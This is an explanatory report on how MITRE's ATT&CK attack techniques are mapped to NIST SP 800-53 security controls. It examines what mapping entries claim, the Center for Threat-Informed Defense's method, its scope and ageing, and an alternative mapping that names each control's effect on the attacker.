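# Mapping ATT&amp;CK techniques to security control catalogs such as NIST SP 800-53

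## What ATT&amp;CK and control catalogs contain, and what a mapping between them says

ATT&CK is a public catalog of the methods attackers have used against computer systems. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, compiles it from reports of real intrusions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes SP 800-53, a catalog of safeguards called controls, which range from login rules to locks on server rooms. A mapping links entries in one catalog to entries in the other, so a defender worried about a particular attack can look up the controls that supposedly help against it.

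US federal agencies must implement a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls, and private companies can choose to use the catalog. For a company that develops advanced AI, the most valuable thing to protect may be its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Such a company must decide which of several hundred controls it needs, and a mapping might let it choose them based on the attacks it expects. Whether that works depends on what a mapping entry means, and therefore on what the ATT&CK technique and the control it links each describe.

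### One ATT&CK entry: Brute Force

MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Force* (T1110, 2017) describes attackers who get into accounts by systematically guessing passwords. They can submit guesses to a live service, which checks each one. They can also work offline from stolen password hashes (the scrambled values a system stores in place of passwords), checking guesses on their own computers without using the victim's login page.

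Brute Force is a technique, ATT&CK's word for a way of reaching a goal. The goal is the tactic, which for T1110 is credential access, as the security vendor Palo Alto Networks notes. Under the technique sit four sub-techniques, or more specific forms of it:

- Password Guessing (T1110.001) tries password after password at a live login.
- Password Cracking (T1110.002) is the offline form.
- Password Spraying (T1110.003) tries a few common passwords against many accounts.
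- Credential Stuffing (T1110.004) tries pairs of usernames and passwords that leaked from some other service.

The entry for T1110 then lists 26 procedure examples, each a line or two recording that a named group, campaign or piece of software used the technique. For instance, during the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electric power system, the group Sandworm Team ran a script that tried to authenticate to multiple machines. In a more recent example, someone attacking Mexican government systems used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to brute-force remote logins.

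The entry also lists mitigations, which are ATT&CK's own broad classes of preventive measure. T1110 has four: account use policies (M1036), which include locking an account after repeated failed logins; multi-factor authentication (M1032); password policies (M1027); and user account management (M1018), which here means resetting accounts whose credentials have leaked. The advice is brief, and under password policies it only refers readers to NIST's guidelines. It matters for any mapping that the procedure examples are evidence that attackers use the technique, but the entry has no comparable record of attacks that the mitigations stopped.

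The current release of ATT&CK is version 20, dated October 13, 2026. Its main part, which covers ordinary company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). With 44 mitigations for about 700 techniques and sub-techniques, each mitigation has to be general. Major releases come out about every six months and can change the structure as well as the contents. For example, MITRE ATT&CK announced in April 2026 that version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into two. A mapping made for an older release therefore needs updating.

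### One control: a limit on failed logins

NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. For example, AC-7, Unsuccessful Logon Attempts, belongs to the Access Control family. It requires the organization to enforce a limit on a user's consecutive failed logins within a given period, and the system to respond automatically when someone exceeds that limit.

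NIST lets the organization set the number of attempts and the period, and choose the response from a list: lock the account for a set time, lock it until an administrator releases it, delay the next login prompt, notify an administrator, or do something else. These values become part of the control, and an assessor judges the control against the completed statement. NIST warns that two controls with the same identifier may not offer the same protection, because their values can differ.

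The limits that organizations set for AC-7 can differ a lot. According to myctrl.tools, a third-party site that reproduces control texts, the US Defense Department allows privileged users three failures, after which an administrator must unlock the account. Ordinary users may get ten, with an automatic unlock after 30 minutes, if the system also limits the rate of attempts. Ten guesses per half hour is about 20 an hour against one account. MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Force* (2020) records, in its entry for Password Guessing, a tool of the Russian group APT28 that typically sent over 300 attempts an hour. The Defense Department's settings would severely limit that tool. A company that set its limit at 1,000 attempts per hour would also have completed AC-7, but a tool working at 300 an hour would never trigger the lockout.

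Many controls also have control enhancements, numbered additions that extend or strengthen the base control. AC-7 has three in force. AC-7(2) wipes a mobile device after too many failed login attempts, AC-7(3) limits biometric attempts, and AC-7(4) lets a user who has run out of password attempts log in with a different factor. An enhancement is not always an extra obstacle to an attacker, since AC-7(4) is meant mainly to help locked-out employees. NIST also says that an enhancement's number does not indicate its strength or priority.

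The catalog also has a broader purpose than ATT&CK. NIST wrote it to address human error, natural disasters, structural failures and privacy risks as well as hostile attacks. A control that provides a backup power supply may well have no counterpart in ATT&CK, and its absence from a mapping does not mean the control is less useful.

The latest version of SP 800-53 is Release 5.2.0, dated August 27, 2025. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), updated in July 2026, lists no newer release. Release 5.2.0 dealt with software updates and patches (NIST, 2025) and did not change AC-7.

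### How organizations normally choose controls

No organization implements the whole catalog. To choose controls, an organization usually starts by rating its system under the federal standard FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). The rating depends on how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads information they should not), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) or availability (nobody can use it). The impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

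A system takes the highest rating of any information on it, and the highest of its three ratings then sets the level of the whole system:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

In one of the standard's examples, a contracting office's system holds sensitive contract information and routine administrative files. The contract information rates moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and the administrative files rate low on all three. The system takes the highest of these ratings, so it is moderate-impact. By the same rule, an AI developer that considered the theft of its model weights catastrophic would have a high-impact system, however it rated availability.

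The level then determines the baseline, the set of controls and enhancements from which the organization must start. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, or SP 800-53B, defines baselines for low, moderate and high impact. AC-7 is in all three, but its enhancements are in none. AC-6 (Least Privilege) is in the moderate and high baselines, and CA-8 (Penetration Testing) is only in the high one. Some controls are in no baseline, so they apply only if an organization decides to add them.

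Adding them is part of tailoring. The organization fills in the blanks, drops controls that do not apply, replaces infeasible ones, and adds to the baseline where its risks call for more. It must record a reason for every control it drops. When a class of systems needs the same tailoring, a community can publish it as an overlay, which lists the controls to add, remove or change and often fills in the blanks. Industrial control systems have one, and NIST has worked on overlays for AI.

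The procedure starts from the harm that a breach would do. Organizations are supposed to combine FIPS 199 ratings with threat information, and NIST allows for threats both in drawing up the baselines and in tailoring them. But no step requires anyone to go through a list of attacker techniques. NIST also says the baselines do not address insiders or advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who stay in a network for a long time. Both threats matter a great deal to an AI developer. An organization that faces either will probably need additional controls, which the baselines do not specify.

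A mapping could fill that gap, because a defender could list the techniques that such attackers use and look up the controls for each. NIST's risk management guidance allows for this. It includes a second approach, in which an organization generates its own selection of controls without starting from a baseline. A more modest use of a mapping is to find known techniques that no control in an existing selection addresses.

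### What a mapping entry claims

A mapping is a set of pairs (*c*, *t*), called entries, where *c* is a control that can help against *t*, a technique or sub-technique. The same control or technique can appear in many entries. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), which publishes the most widely used mappings, lists 14 entries linking SP 800-53 to Password Guessing.

The bare pair does not say how the control and the technique are related. Someone who reads "AC-7, T1110" could take it in at least four ways:

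1. The control is relevant. It deals with the same part of the system as the technique.
2. The control reduces the attacker's chance of success.
3. The control is sufficient. With it in place, the technique fails even if nothing else stands in the way.
4. The control has been shown to work, in an experiment or in data on real incidents.

The third claim implies the second, which implies the first. The fourth is about evidence, and a control could satisfy the second claim for years without anyone measuring it.

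For AC-7 and Brute Force, the first claim is true because NIST's discussion of the control mentions brute force attacks. Whether the second is true depends on which form of the technique the attacker uses.

| Sub-technique | What the attacker does | What a limit on failed logins does |
|---|---|---|
| Password Guessing | Tries many passwords at a live login | Slows the attacker, by an amount that depends on the blanks |
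| Password Cracking | Tests guesses offline against stolen hashes | Nothing, because no login takes place |
| Password Spraying | Tries a few passwords on each of many accounts | Little, if the attacker stays under the limit on each account |
| Credential Stuffing | Tries leaked pairs, often once per account | Little, because one or two tries rarely reach the limit |

An entry for a whole technique hides these differences, and an entry for a sub-technique can hide some of them too. For example, MITRE ATT&CK attaches the lockout mitigation, M1036, to Credential Stuffing, where a lockout by itself should seldom trigger. This entry is weak as a claim that lockouts reduce the attack's success, but it is defensible as a claim of relevance, and M1036 also covers other measures, such as blocking logins from unexpected locations.

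The third claim is false for AC-7 and will be false for most controls. NIST writes that meeting a security requirement "seldom derives from a single control" and usually takes a set of controls that reinforce one another. ATT&CK likewise lists four mitigations for Brute Force.

An audit cannot establish the fourth claim. An auditor who passes an organization on AC-7 has confirmed that the limit on failed logons exists and matches the values the organization chose. Finding out whether accounts with the limit suffer fewer break-ins would require comparing them with accounts that lack it, or comparing the same accounts before and after the limit was introduced.

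Publishers sometimes label a mapping to narrow its meaning. One Center for Threat-Informed Defense entry links a password-management control from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to T1110 with the label "mitigates" and a written comment. Other entries link T1110 to brute force terms in VERIS, a vocabulary for describing security incidents, with the weaker label "related-to". "Mitigates" comes close to the second claim and "related-to" amounts only to the first, and neither label implies more than that. NIST is also cautious about the tables that map SP 800-53 to other standards, though ATT&CK is not one of them. It writes that the tables give a "general indication" of what the controls cover and that the analysis behind them "can be subjective".

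How much this matters depends on how the mapping is used. The first claim alone is useful to someone checking an existing set of controls, because a technique with no relevant control is worth investigating. The usual summary of such a check is coverage, the share of techniques with at least one mapped control. A technique counts as covered whether the control stops the attack or barely slows it, so a high coverage figure is much less informative than a specific gap.

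Choosing controls requires more from the mapping. A company that selects every control mapped to every technique on its list relies on the second claim. Some techniques have a dozen or more controls, so the resulting list of controls may be too long to help the company set priorities. To shorten it, the company has to drop some controls because others already deal with the same technique. If it keeps only one control per technique, it relies on the third claim.

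## MITRE's mapping of NIST SP 800-53 controls to techniques

CTID published its mapping of SP 800-53 to ATT&CK in December 2020. According to MITRE's announcement, its partners were AttackIQ, a company that sells tools for testing defenses; the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit with its own list of recommended controls; and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Richard Struse, then CTID's director, acknowledged in CyberScoop's *Here comes the bride* that other organizations had already made similar mappings. He said CTID wanted to do the job thoroughly and publish the result so that others could start with it and then "tune it and validate" it themselves.

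According to *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), organizations can use the mapping to assess their "security control coverage against real-world threats" and as a foundation for bringing ATT&CK's threat information into risk management. It also saves them from making a first version themselves, so they have more time to work out how controls relate to threats in their own environment. CTID thus offers a starting point and does not promise in this statement that the mapped controls add up to an adequate set. AttackIQ went further from the beginning, telling CyberScoop that one of its products used the mapping to identify risks arising from non-compliance with NIST's catalog. This use treats a missing control as a risk, which is reasonable only if the individual entries in the mapping are good.

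### How CTID makes an entry

Eikelenboom (2025), in *MITRE ATT&CK and NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, a master's thesis that applies the mapping to ransomware, counts 322 controls in SP 800-53 and 637 techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK. Checking every pair would take more than 200,000 judgments. CTID's analysts narrow the search by using ATT&CK's own mitigations as a bridge, in four steps:

1. They read one ATT&CK mitigation and work out what it is meant to prevent.
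2. They read each technique and sub-technique to which ATT&CK attaches that mitigation, taking each separately because the details may call for different controls.
3. They look for controls that fit the intent of the mitigation and are relevant to the technique.
4. They check these candidates against the scope rules and record the ones that remain as entries.

CTID illustrates the steps with OS Credential Dumping (T1003), in which an attacker who already has access to a machine copies passwords or password hashes from its operating system. The analyst begins with the mitigation Credential Access Protection (M1043), which ATT&CK links to T1003 and to the sub-technique LSASS Memory (T1003.001), where the attacker reads credentials from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins. The analyst then selects six relevant controls from four families: AC-3 (Access Enforcement), AC-4 (Information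 Flow Enforcement), CM-2 (Baseline Configuration), CM-6 (Configuration Settings), RA-5 (Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning) and SI-4 (System Monitoring). In the last step, the analyst keeps all six for both the technique and the sub-technique.

An entry made this way means that the control may prevent the technique from succeeding, which is a hedged version of the claim that a control reduces the attacker's chance of success. The published table labels the entry "Protects", which sounds much firmer than "may prevent". The analyst either maps a control to a technique or does not, and as Eikelenboom points out, an entry does not indicate how effective the control is. CTID does grade the strength of protection in some of its other mappings, which cover the security features of cloud vendors' products.

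The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's published table lists 22 controls for T1003 in ATT&CK 14.1. It includes five of the six controls in the worked example, omitting RA-5, and 17 others: AC-2, AC-5, AC-6, AC-16, CA-7, CM-5, CM-7, CP-9, IA-2, IA-4, IA-5, SC-28, SC-39, SI-2, SI-3, SI-7 and SI-12.

Most of the additions probably result from the mapping method rather than from errors. M1043 is only one of several mitigations that ATT&CK attaches to credential dumping, and the analysts repeat the steps for each. The entry for the whole technique also seems to include controls that matter only for some of its sub-techniques. 21 of the 22 controls also appear under at least one of five sub-techniques (NTDS, LSA Secrets, Cached Domain Credentials, DCSync, and the Linux files /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow).

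CP-9, System Backup, is a good example. Among those five sub-techniques, it appears only under NTDS, the database in which Windows keeps the accounts of a whole network. CTID probably included it because backups of the server contain a copy of that database, and CP-9 requires organizations to protect their backups as well as make them. But the table has no column for reasons, so a company that looks up T1003 and finds "System Backup" in the list may well conclude that it needs more frequent backups, which would not stop anyone from stealing passwords.

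The absence of RA-5 is harder to explain. CTID has remade the table for several later ATT&CK releases and revised some entries after user feedback, but the release notes on its old project site do not mention this change. A possible reason is that scanning finds unpatched software, and an attacker with administrator rights can dump credentials without exploiting any flaw. The same reasoning would also remove SI-2 (Flaw Remediation), which is mostly about patching, but SI-2 is still in the list.

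Some entries look like mistakes. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) maps IA-2, which requires users to identify themselves when they log in, to Double File Extension (T1036.007), in which an attacker gives a program a name like "invoice.pdf.exe" so that it looks like a document. A login check seems unlikely to stop a logged-in employee from opening the file. CTID acknowledges in *Thanks for contributing to attack-control-framework-mappings* that mapping controls to ATT&CK "can be a subjective process", and it invites corrections. Jon Baker, who directed research and development at CTID, said in Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls* that such mappings are "often error prone and difficult to maintain".

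Written reasons would make the errors easier to find, and CTID now supplies them in some newer work. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) describes a mapping of the Cloud Security Alliance's controls that uses the same four steps and includes an explanation of how each control mitigates the technique.

### How large the mapping is

In October 2025 the table from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense had 5,047 entries, which linked 107 controls to techniques and sub-techniques. That is about a third of the controls in SP 800-53. The entries are spread very unevenly among the families:

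| Control family | Controls mapped | Entries | Entries per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Control (AC) | 18 | 1,328 | 74 |
| Configuration Management (CM) | 9 | 1,120 | 124 |
| System and Information Integrity (SI) | 12 | 1,085 | 90 |
| System and Communications Protection (SC) | 31 | 513 | 17 |
| Identification and Authentication (IA) | 10 | 353 | 35 |
| Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA) | 4 | 277 | 69 |
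| System and Services Acquisition (SA) | 10 | 126 | 13 |
| Risk Assessment (RA) | 3 | 122 | 41 |
| Contingency Planning (CP) | 5 | 65 | 13 |
| Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) | 4 | 52 | 13 |
| Media Protection (MP) | 1 | 6 | 6 |

AC, CM and SI together account for 70% of all entries. This seems to reflect how general their controls are more than how much protection they give. CM-2 requires an organization to document and maintain a standard configuration for its systems, and CM-6 requires it to choose secure settings. Nearly any technical defense involves a setting, so these two controls can be mapped to almost any technique. Each appears on 25 of the first 31 techniques and sub-techniques in the table. The SC family has far more mapped controls, but many are specific, such as SC-41, which covers disabling ports and input/output devices. A specific control will have few entries even if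 it works very well against the techniques it addresses.

CTID's project page still gives a different total, the "over 6,300" mappings that MITRE announced at the launch. Several corrections followed soon after. According to CTID's release notes, version 1.1 removed entries that linked techniques to control enhancements by mistake. Version 1.2 removed duplicates. Version 1.3 removed the policy controls that open each family, such as AC-1, and dealt with controls that NIST had withdrawn. The oldest table still on Mappings Explorer, for ATT&CK 8.2, has 4,191 entries. The corrections therefore probably removed about a third of the original entries, and the total then grew by a fifth as CTID extended the mapping to newer ATT&CK releases. This account is partly inference, because the notes do not give the number of entries that each correction removed. The figure to use for the ATT&CK 14.1 table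 is 5,047.

### What the scope rules leave out

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) never considered most of the 215 or so controls with no entry, so a missing entry doesn't mean a control is useless against attackers. *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* limits the work to technical and operational controls, because CTID wanted controls that correspond to ATT&CK's mitigations and techniques and regards management controls as matters of policy. Blocking USB devices and making backups are in scope, but writing a backup policy and putting the system in a locked room are not.

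On these grounds CTID leaves out nine of the 20 families entirely:

| Family left out | CTID's stated reason |
|---|---|
| Awareness and Training (AT) | Gives general awareness and does not mitigate specific threats |
| Audit and Accountability (AU) | Detects successful attacks and does not mitigate specific threats |
| Incident Response (IR) | Detects incidents and does not mitigate specific threats |
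| Maintenance (MA) | Concerns maintenance procedures and is not threat-specific |
| Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) | Concerns the management and protection of physical space |
| Planning (PL) | Concerns high-level security plans and is not threat-specific |
| Program Management (PM) | Concerns organization-wide programs |
| Personnel Security (PS) | Concerns procedures for managing individuals |
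| Personally Identifiable Information Processing and Transparency (PT) | Is procedural |

CTID's reasons for leaving out control families vary in quality. Leaving out planning documents makes sense because they do not stop a particular technique. The reason for leaving out Incident Response applies to IR-5 (Incident Monitoring), which CTID uses as its example, but not to IR-4 (Incident Handling), which includes containing an intruder and removing them from the network. For physical protection, CTID only describes what the family covers, which does not justify leaving it out. This omission matters for an AI developer with model weights on its disks, because a thief who takes a disk has stolen the data.

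Other rules apply to all control families. CTID excludes techniques that take place before the attacker gets in, such as reconnaissance, and techniques aimed at network devices such as routers and switches, which ATT&CK added in version 8. It maps whole controls but not their enhancements, and doesn't explain why.

CTID also excludes controls that can only monitor an attacker. Vulnerability scanning (RA-5 in CTID's table, but misnumbered RA-4 on its scope page) remains in scope because it can lead an organization to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. CTID does not count deterrence, the chance that attackers hold back because they think someone is watching.

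CTID has not applied the monitoring rule consistently. SI-4, System Monitoring, appears on 30 of the first 31 techniques and sub-techniques in the table, and CA-7, Continuous Monitoring, appears on 22. The rule excludes controls that "only" monitor, so including SI-4 might be justified because an organization might implement it with a tool that also blocks suspicious traffic. That justification is weaker for CA-7, under which an organization keeps checking whether its security measures are in place and working. NIST's discussion of CA-7, reproduced in CTID's *NIST 800-53 CA-7*, lists IR-5 among the controls that may contain specific monitoring requirements, and IR-5 is CTID's own example of a control to leave out. CTID also includes the CA family partly because its controls are for "monitoring and assessing security", which is close to its reason for excluding AU.

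Monitoring is often worth having, so following these entries is not necessarily a mistake. But an organization that picks controls purely from the mapping will select SI-4 repeatedly and never select any of the AU controls, which require systems to record events and keep the logs. Without those logs, the organization has much less to monitor.

The inconsistency also affects research that counts entries. Eikelenboom took the techniques of eight ransomware groups from US government advisories, looked up the controls for each technique, and counted how often each control appeared. SI-4 appeared most often, at 132 times. Eikelenboom then linked the controls to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a shorter list of security outcomes sorted under headings such as Protect and Detect. Detect received 44% of the total count and Protect 38%. Eikelenboom noticed that this was strange, since CTID had put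 detection out of scope, but still concluded that organizations facing ransomware should prioritize detection. The data do not support that conclusion very well, because if SI-4 is mapped to nearly every technique, it will rank near the top for almost any group of attackers, whether or not monitoring is an especially good defense against them.

CTID corrects breaches of its rules when it finds them. The table for ATT&CK 8.2 has two entries for a control in the Planning family, which no longer appear in the table for 14.1. Removing SI-4 and CA-7 would be a much bigger change because they are so common.

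### Same controls, different attacks

Users also need the mapping to distinguish between attacks that call for different defenses, but it often does not. T1001 (Data Obfuscation) covers attackers who disguise the traffic between a compromised machine and their own servers. In T1029 (Scheduled Transfer), they send stolen data out only at certain times so that it blends in with normal activity. In T1030 (Data Transfer Size Limits), they send it in pieces small enough to avoid setting off an alert.

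The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists the same seven controls for all three: AC-4 (Information Flow Enforcement), CA-7 (Continuous Monitoring), CM-2 (Baseline Configuration), CM-6 (Configuration Settings), SC-7 (Boundary Protection), SI-3 (Malicious Code Protection) and SI-4 (System Monitoring). It also lists these seven for the three sub-techniques of T1001.

These entries are reasonable, since a firewall that lets a server connect only to a few approved addresses, which would come under AC-4 and SC-7, should help in every case. But if the attacker has found a permitted route out, the defender needs a different method for each technique. To catch data leaving in small pieces, the defender has to add up everything a machine sends over days or weeks. To catch scheduled transfers, it helps to know what the machine normally sends at that hour. Disguised traffic calls for inspecting the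 content. A company could satisfy all seven controls without doing any of this, and the mapping would not show that anything was missing.

The method makes such results likely. Techniques that share an ATT&CK mitigation start with the same candidate controls, and if the mitigation and the controls are both broad, little distinguishes the techniques. Within credential dumping, CTID lists the same 14 controls for LSA Secrets, which Windows stores, and for the password files on Linux. One of the 14 is SC-39 (Process Isolation), which keeps running programs out of one another's memory. This control makes sense for an attack on memory but does little to stop someone from reading a file.

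Some similar attacks also have very different controls. CTID lists 12 controls for stealing data over a channel with symmetric encryption (T1048.001), where both ends use the same key. For asymmetric encryption (T1048.002), where the keys differ, it lists at least 22, and the additions include least privilege and the protection of stored data. It is hard to see why limiting access to a file would help only if the thief later used one kind of encryption. The difference may come from ATT&CK. If ATT&CK attaches more mitigations to one sub-technique than to the other, the four steps would carry that difference into the mapping.

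The mapping also loses detail because it omits control enhancements. SSH is the standard way to log in to a server remotely, and attackers use it with stolen credentials (T1021.004). CTID maps this sub-technique to IA-2, which an ordinary password satisfies. An attacker who has stolen the password can still log in, so IA-2 alone doesn't stop them. The enhancement IA-2(1) requires multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, so a stolen password is no longer enough to log in to one. The entry is therefore true only if an enhancement is in place, and the mapping has no way to include that condition.

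ATT&CK is more precise here, since it has a mitigation specifically for multi-factor authentication (M1032). SP 800-53 puts the requirement for multi-factor login in the enhancements to IA-2. An analyst who starts with M1032 but may record only whole controls has to record IA-2, so the mapping doesn't show that the mitigation was specifically multi-factor authentication.

NIST's baselines do not have this problem. The low, moderate and high baselines all include IA-2(1), so an organization that starts with any of them has to use multi-factor login for its administrators. An organization that builds its list only from the mapping has to require no more than IA-2, which is weaker, even though its approach is more threat-based. The same can happen with many other controls, because CTID maps none of the 867 enhancements that Eikelenboom counts in SP 800-53, 25 of which belong to SI-4.

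### How the mapping ages

ATT&CK is released twice a year, so a mapping soon becomes outdated. Bergeron (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK*, reports that ATT&CK added 107 techniques and modified 480 between versions 9 and 16, counting sub-techniques. Version 16 came out on October 31, 2024, according to MITRE ATT&CK, about three and a half years after version 9. The catalog had fewer than 650 techniques and sub-techniques at the time, so most entries in a version 9 mapping would have pointed to one that MITRE had since modified.

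Many edits to ATT&CK only improve the description of an existing attack, and a control that worked before such an edit will still work after it. Bergeron's warning that "a version 8 defense may not protect against a version 12 adversary" is therefore a little too strong. New techniques are the bigger problem because they have no entries in the mapping. A technique may have no mapped controls because no control helps, because CTID put it out of scope, or because it is newer than the mapping. Only the first reason is about defense, but a coverage percentage doesn't distinguish between the three.

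The SP 800-53 mapping is now well behind ATT&CK. In October 2025, the newest version on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's site covered ATT&CK 14.1, and older ones covered 12.1, 10.1, 9.0 and 8.2. MITRE has published six major releases of ATT&CK since 14.1, most recently version 19 in April 2026 and version 20 on October 13, 2026. ATT&CK now has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, 69 more than Eikelenboom counted in late 2024, when it had already moved beyond 14.1. At least 69 of these, about a tenth, therefore cannot have an entry in the 14.1 mapping.

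The mapping covers Revisions 4 and 5 of SP 800-53. CTID based the Revision 5 mapping on NIST's September 2020 text, and as of July 2021 it had not yet evaluated NIST's December 2020 update. CTID now labels the mapping only "rev5" on the site, so a user cannot tell whether it has reviewed the later updates, including Release 5.2.0 of August 2025.

CTID did plan to fix the drift. MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that then ran CTID, announced Mappings Explorer in April 2024 to bring all the mappings together, as MITRE Engenuity's *Center for Threat-Informed Defense Expands Cybersecurity Community Resources for Applying MITRE ATT&CK* (2024) records. In December of that year Bergeron promised a new mapping release every six weeks and put SP 800-53 on the schedule. By September 2025, as the site of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense shows, the program had reached some of the mappings:

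| Mapping | Newest ATT&CK version, December 2024 | Newest ATT&CK version, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 16 (just updated from 9.0) | 16.1 |
| Google Cloud | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| VERIS incident vocabulary | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| Known software vulnerabilities | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Microsoft 365 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The *2025 Impact Report* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), which covers releases up to January 2026, lists no update of the SP 800-53 mapping. CTID reasonably began its updates with some of the oldest mappings, although it did not update the oldest, Azure. It also spent part of the period on new mappings for hardware security features, a financial-sector framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's controls. For 2026, CTID promises "AI-enabled processes" to keep mappings current.

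Users can update a mapping themselves without waiting for CTID. Its tool ATT&CK Sync shows what changed between any two ATT&CK releases, and its Mappings Editor now has the same function built in. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) explains that a user can upload an existing mapping and choose a newer ATT&CK release, and the editor flags every entry whose technique has changed. It shows whether the change was to the technique's number, name, description or mitigations. Changes to mitigations deserve the most attention, since CTID's method starts from them. A person still has to reread the technique and the control to judge whether each flagged entry holds, and most of the 5,047 entries have no written reason for the original mapping to help with that.

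## Two mappings that record how or why a control helps

CTID's SP 800-53 table labels its entries "Protects", so a user cannot tell whether a control is supposed to stop the attacker, slow them down or alert someone. Two other mappings give more detail. One, made by a different team at MITRE for a US Air Force tool, names the effects each control could have on the attacker. The other, which CTID published in January 2026, covers cloud security controls and gives a written reason for each entry.

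### Naming the effect on the attacker

*Cyber Resiliency Approaches and Controls to Mitigate Adversary Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2021) links controls from Revision 5 of SP 800-53 to techniques in ATT&CK 9. It is written for engineers who have to justify adding a control outside the baseline and need to know whether its benefit is worth the cost. An AI developer that expects skilled, well-funded attackers is in the same position. The paper mainly covers cyber resiliency, a system's ability to withstand attacks, recover from them and adapt, but it also includes ordinary measures such as password rules and patching.

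Each entry has one or more potential effects from a fixed vocabulary of 15, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Purpose | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Steer the attack away from real targets | Deter (discourage the attacker), divert (draw the attack to a decoy or other chosen target), deceive (give the attacker false information) |
| Preclude | Keep the attack from having any impact | Preempt (remove the conditions it needs), negate (make it fail when the attacker tries it), expunge (remove anything that may be compromised) |
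| Impede | Make the attack harder | Contain (confine it to a few resources), degrade (make it less effective), delay (make it take longer), exert (make it cost the attacker more effort) |
| Limit | Cut the harm of an attack that succeeds | Shorten (end the harm sooner), reduce (lessen the damage) |
| Expose | Give the defender information | Detect (notice the attack), scrutinize (analyze it), reveal (share what the defender learns) |

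The team went through ATT&CK one tactic at a time. For each technique, they picked controls that would implement each mitigation ATT&CK lists, and assigned effects. They then turned ATT&CK's detection advice into "candidate mitigations" and added more of their own, such as planting false information for the attacker to find. Every control appears beside the mitigation or candidate mitigation it is meant to implement, so a user can see why it is there. Bodeau and colleagues point out that CTID's SP 800-53 mapping does not show which mitigation a control came from.

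For Brute Force, the mapping lists AC-7, which limits failed logins, with the effects "delay" and "exert". These describe a lockout much better than "Protects" does. It gives multi-factor login the effects "delay", "exert" and "negate", and links it to IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), the enhancements that require it for privileged and ordinary accounts. Unlike CTID's mapping, this one includes enhancements.

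The mapping does not cover sub-techniques. The team argues that sub-techniques differ in technical details that rarely change which resiliency controls apply. That may be true, but the mapping also includes other controls for which those details matter. For example, AC-7 helps against online guessing but not offline cracking, yet a single entry covers both.

Bodeau and colleagues call the effects testable hypotheses, and the vocabulary does suggest what to measure. For "delay", a tester can run the technique with and without the control:

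delay = time to succeed with the control − time to succeed without it

If a company sets its AC-7 limit too high to affect a particular tool, the delay is zero, and the hypothesis is false for that company and tool. For "contain", the tester checks whether malware stays within a specified set of resources, and for "shorten", whether the system is working again within a specified time. A tester can't tell from the word "protects" what to measure.

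The Air Force planned to add small scripts for ATT&CK techniques to its tool, so that engineers could run such tests on their own systems. The published effects, however, come from engineering analysis, and the team contrasts this "sharply" with ATT&CK, whose techniques come from observed attacks. An entry in this mapping is therefore more precise than one in CTID's table, but it is not better evidence that the control works. The team also warns that including a control in a system's requirements guarantees no effect, because the result depends on how the organization fills in the control's blanks, implements it and uses it. The labels also don't show how large an effect is, so a control that delays the attacker by a minute would get the same "delay" label as one that delays them by a year.

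The mapping covers some techniques that CTID left out, including reconnaissance, for which it recommends measures such as decoys. But some resiliency controls match no technique. The team explains that a few of these address threats that the main part of ATT&CK does not cover, such as insiders and maintenance staff. An AI developer could not learn from this mapping that it needs those controls.

### Two lists for credential dumping

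For OS Credential Dumping (T1003), Bodeau and colleagues have 13 entries, eight of which are enhancements:

| Control or enhancement | Potential effects | Base control in CTID's list? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, Account Management | Preempt, exert | Yes |
| AC-2(1), Automated System Account Management | Preempt, exert | Yes |
| AC-2(7), Privileged User Accounts | Negate, exert | Yes |
| AC-6(7), Review of User Privileges | Negate, exert | Yes |
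| CM-7(2), Prevent Program Execution | Preempt | Yes |
| IA-5, Authenticator Management | Preempt, exert | Yes |
| SC-28(1), Cryptographic Protection | Delay, exert | Yes |
| SC-29(1), Virtualization Techniques | Preempt, exert | No |
| CA-8, Penetration Testing | Preempt | No |
| CA-8(2), Red Team Exercises | Preempt | No |
| AT-3, Role-Based Training | Negate, exert | No, family out of scope |
| AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Detect | No, family out of scope |
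| IR-4(13), Behavior Analysis | Detect | No, family out of scope |

Comparing this with the 22 controls that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists requires reducing the enhancements to their base controls, which leaves ten. The two lists share five controls, or 19% of the 27 in either list: AC-2, AC-6, CM-7, IA-5 and SC-28. Without the reduction, they share only AC-2 and IA-5.

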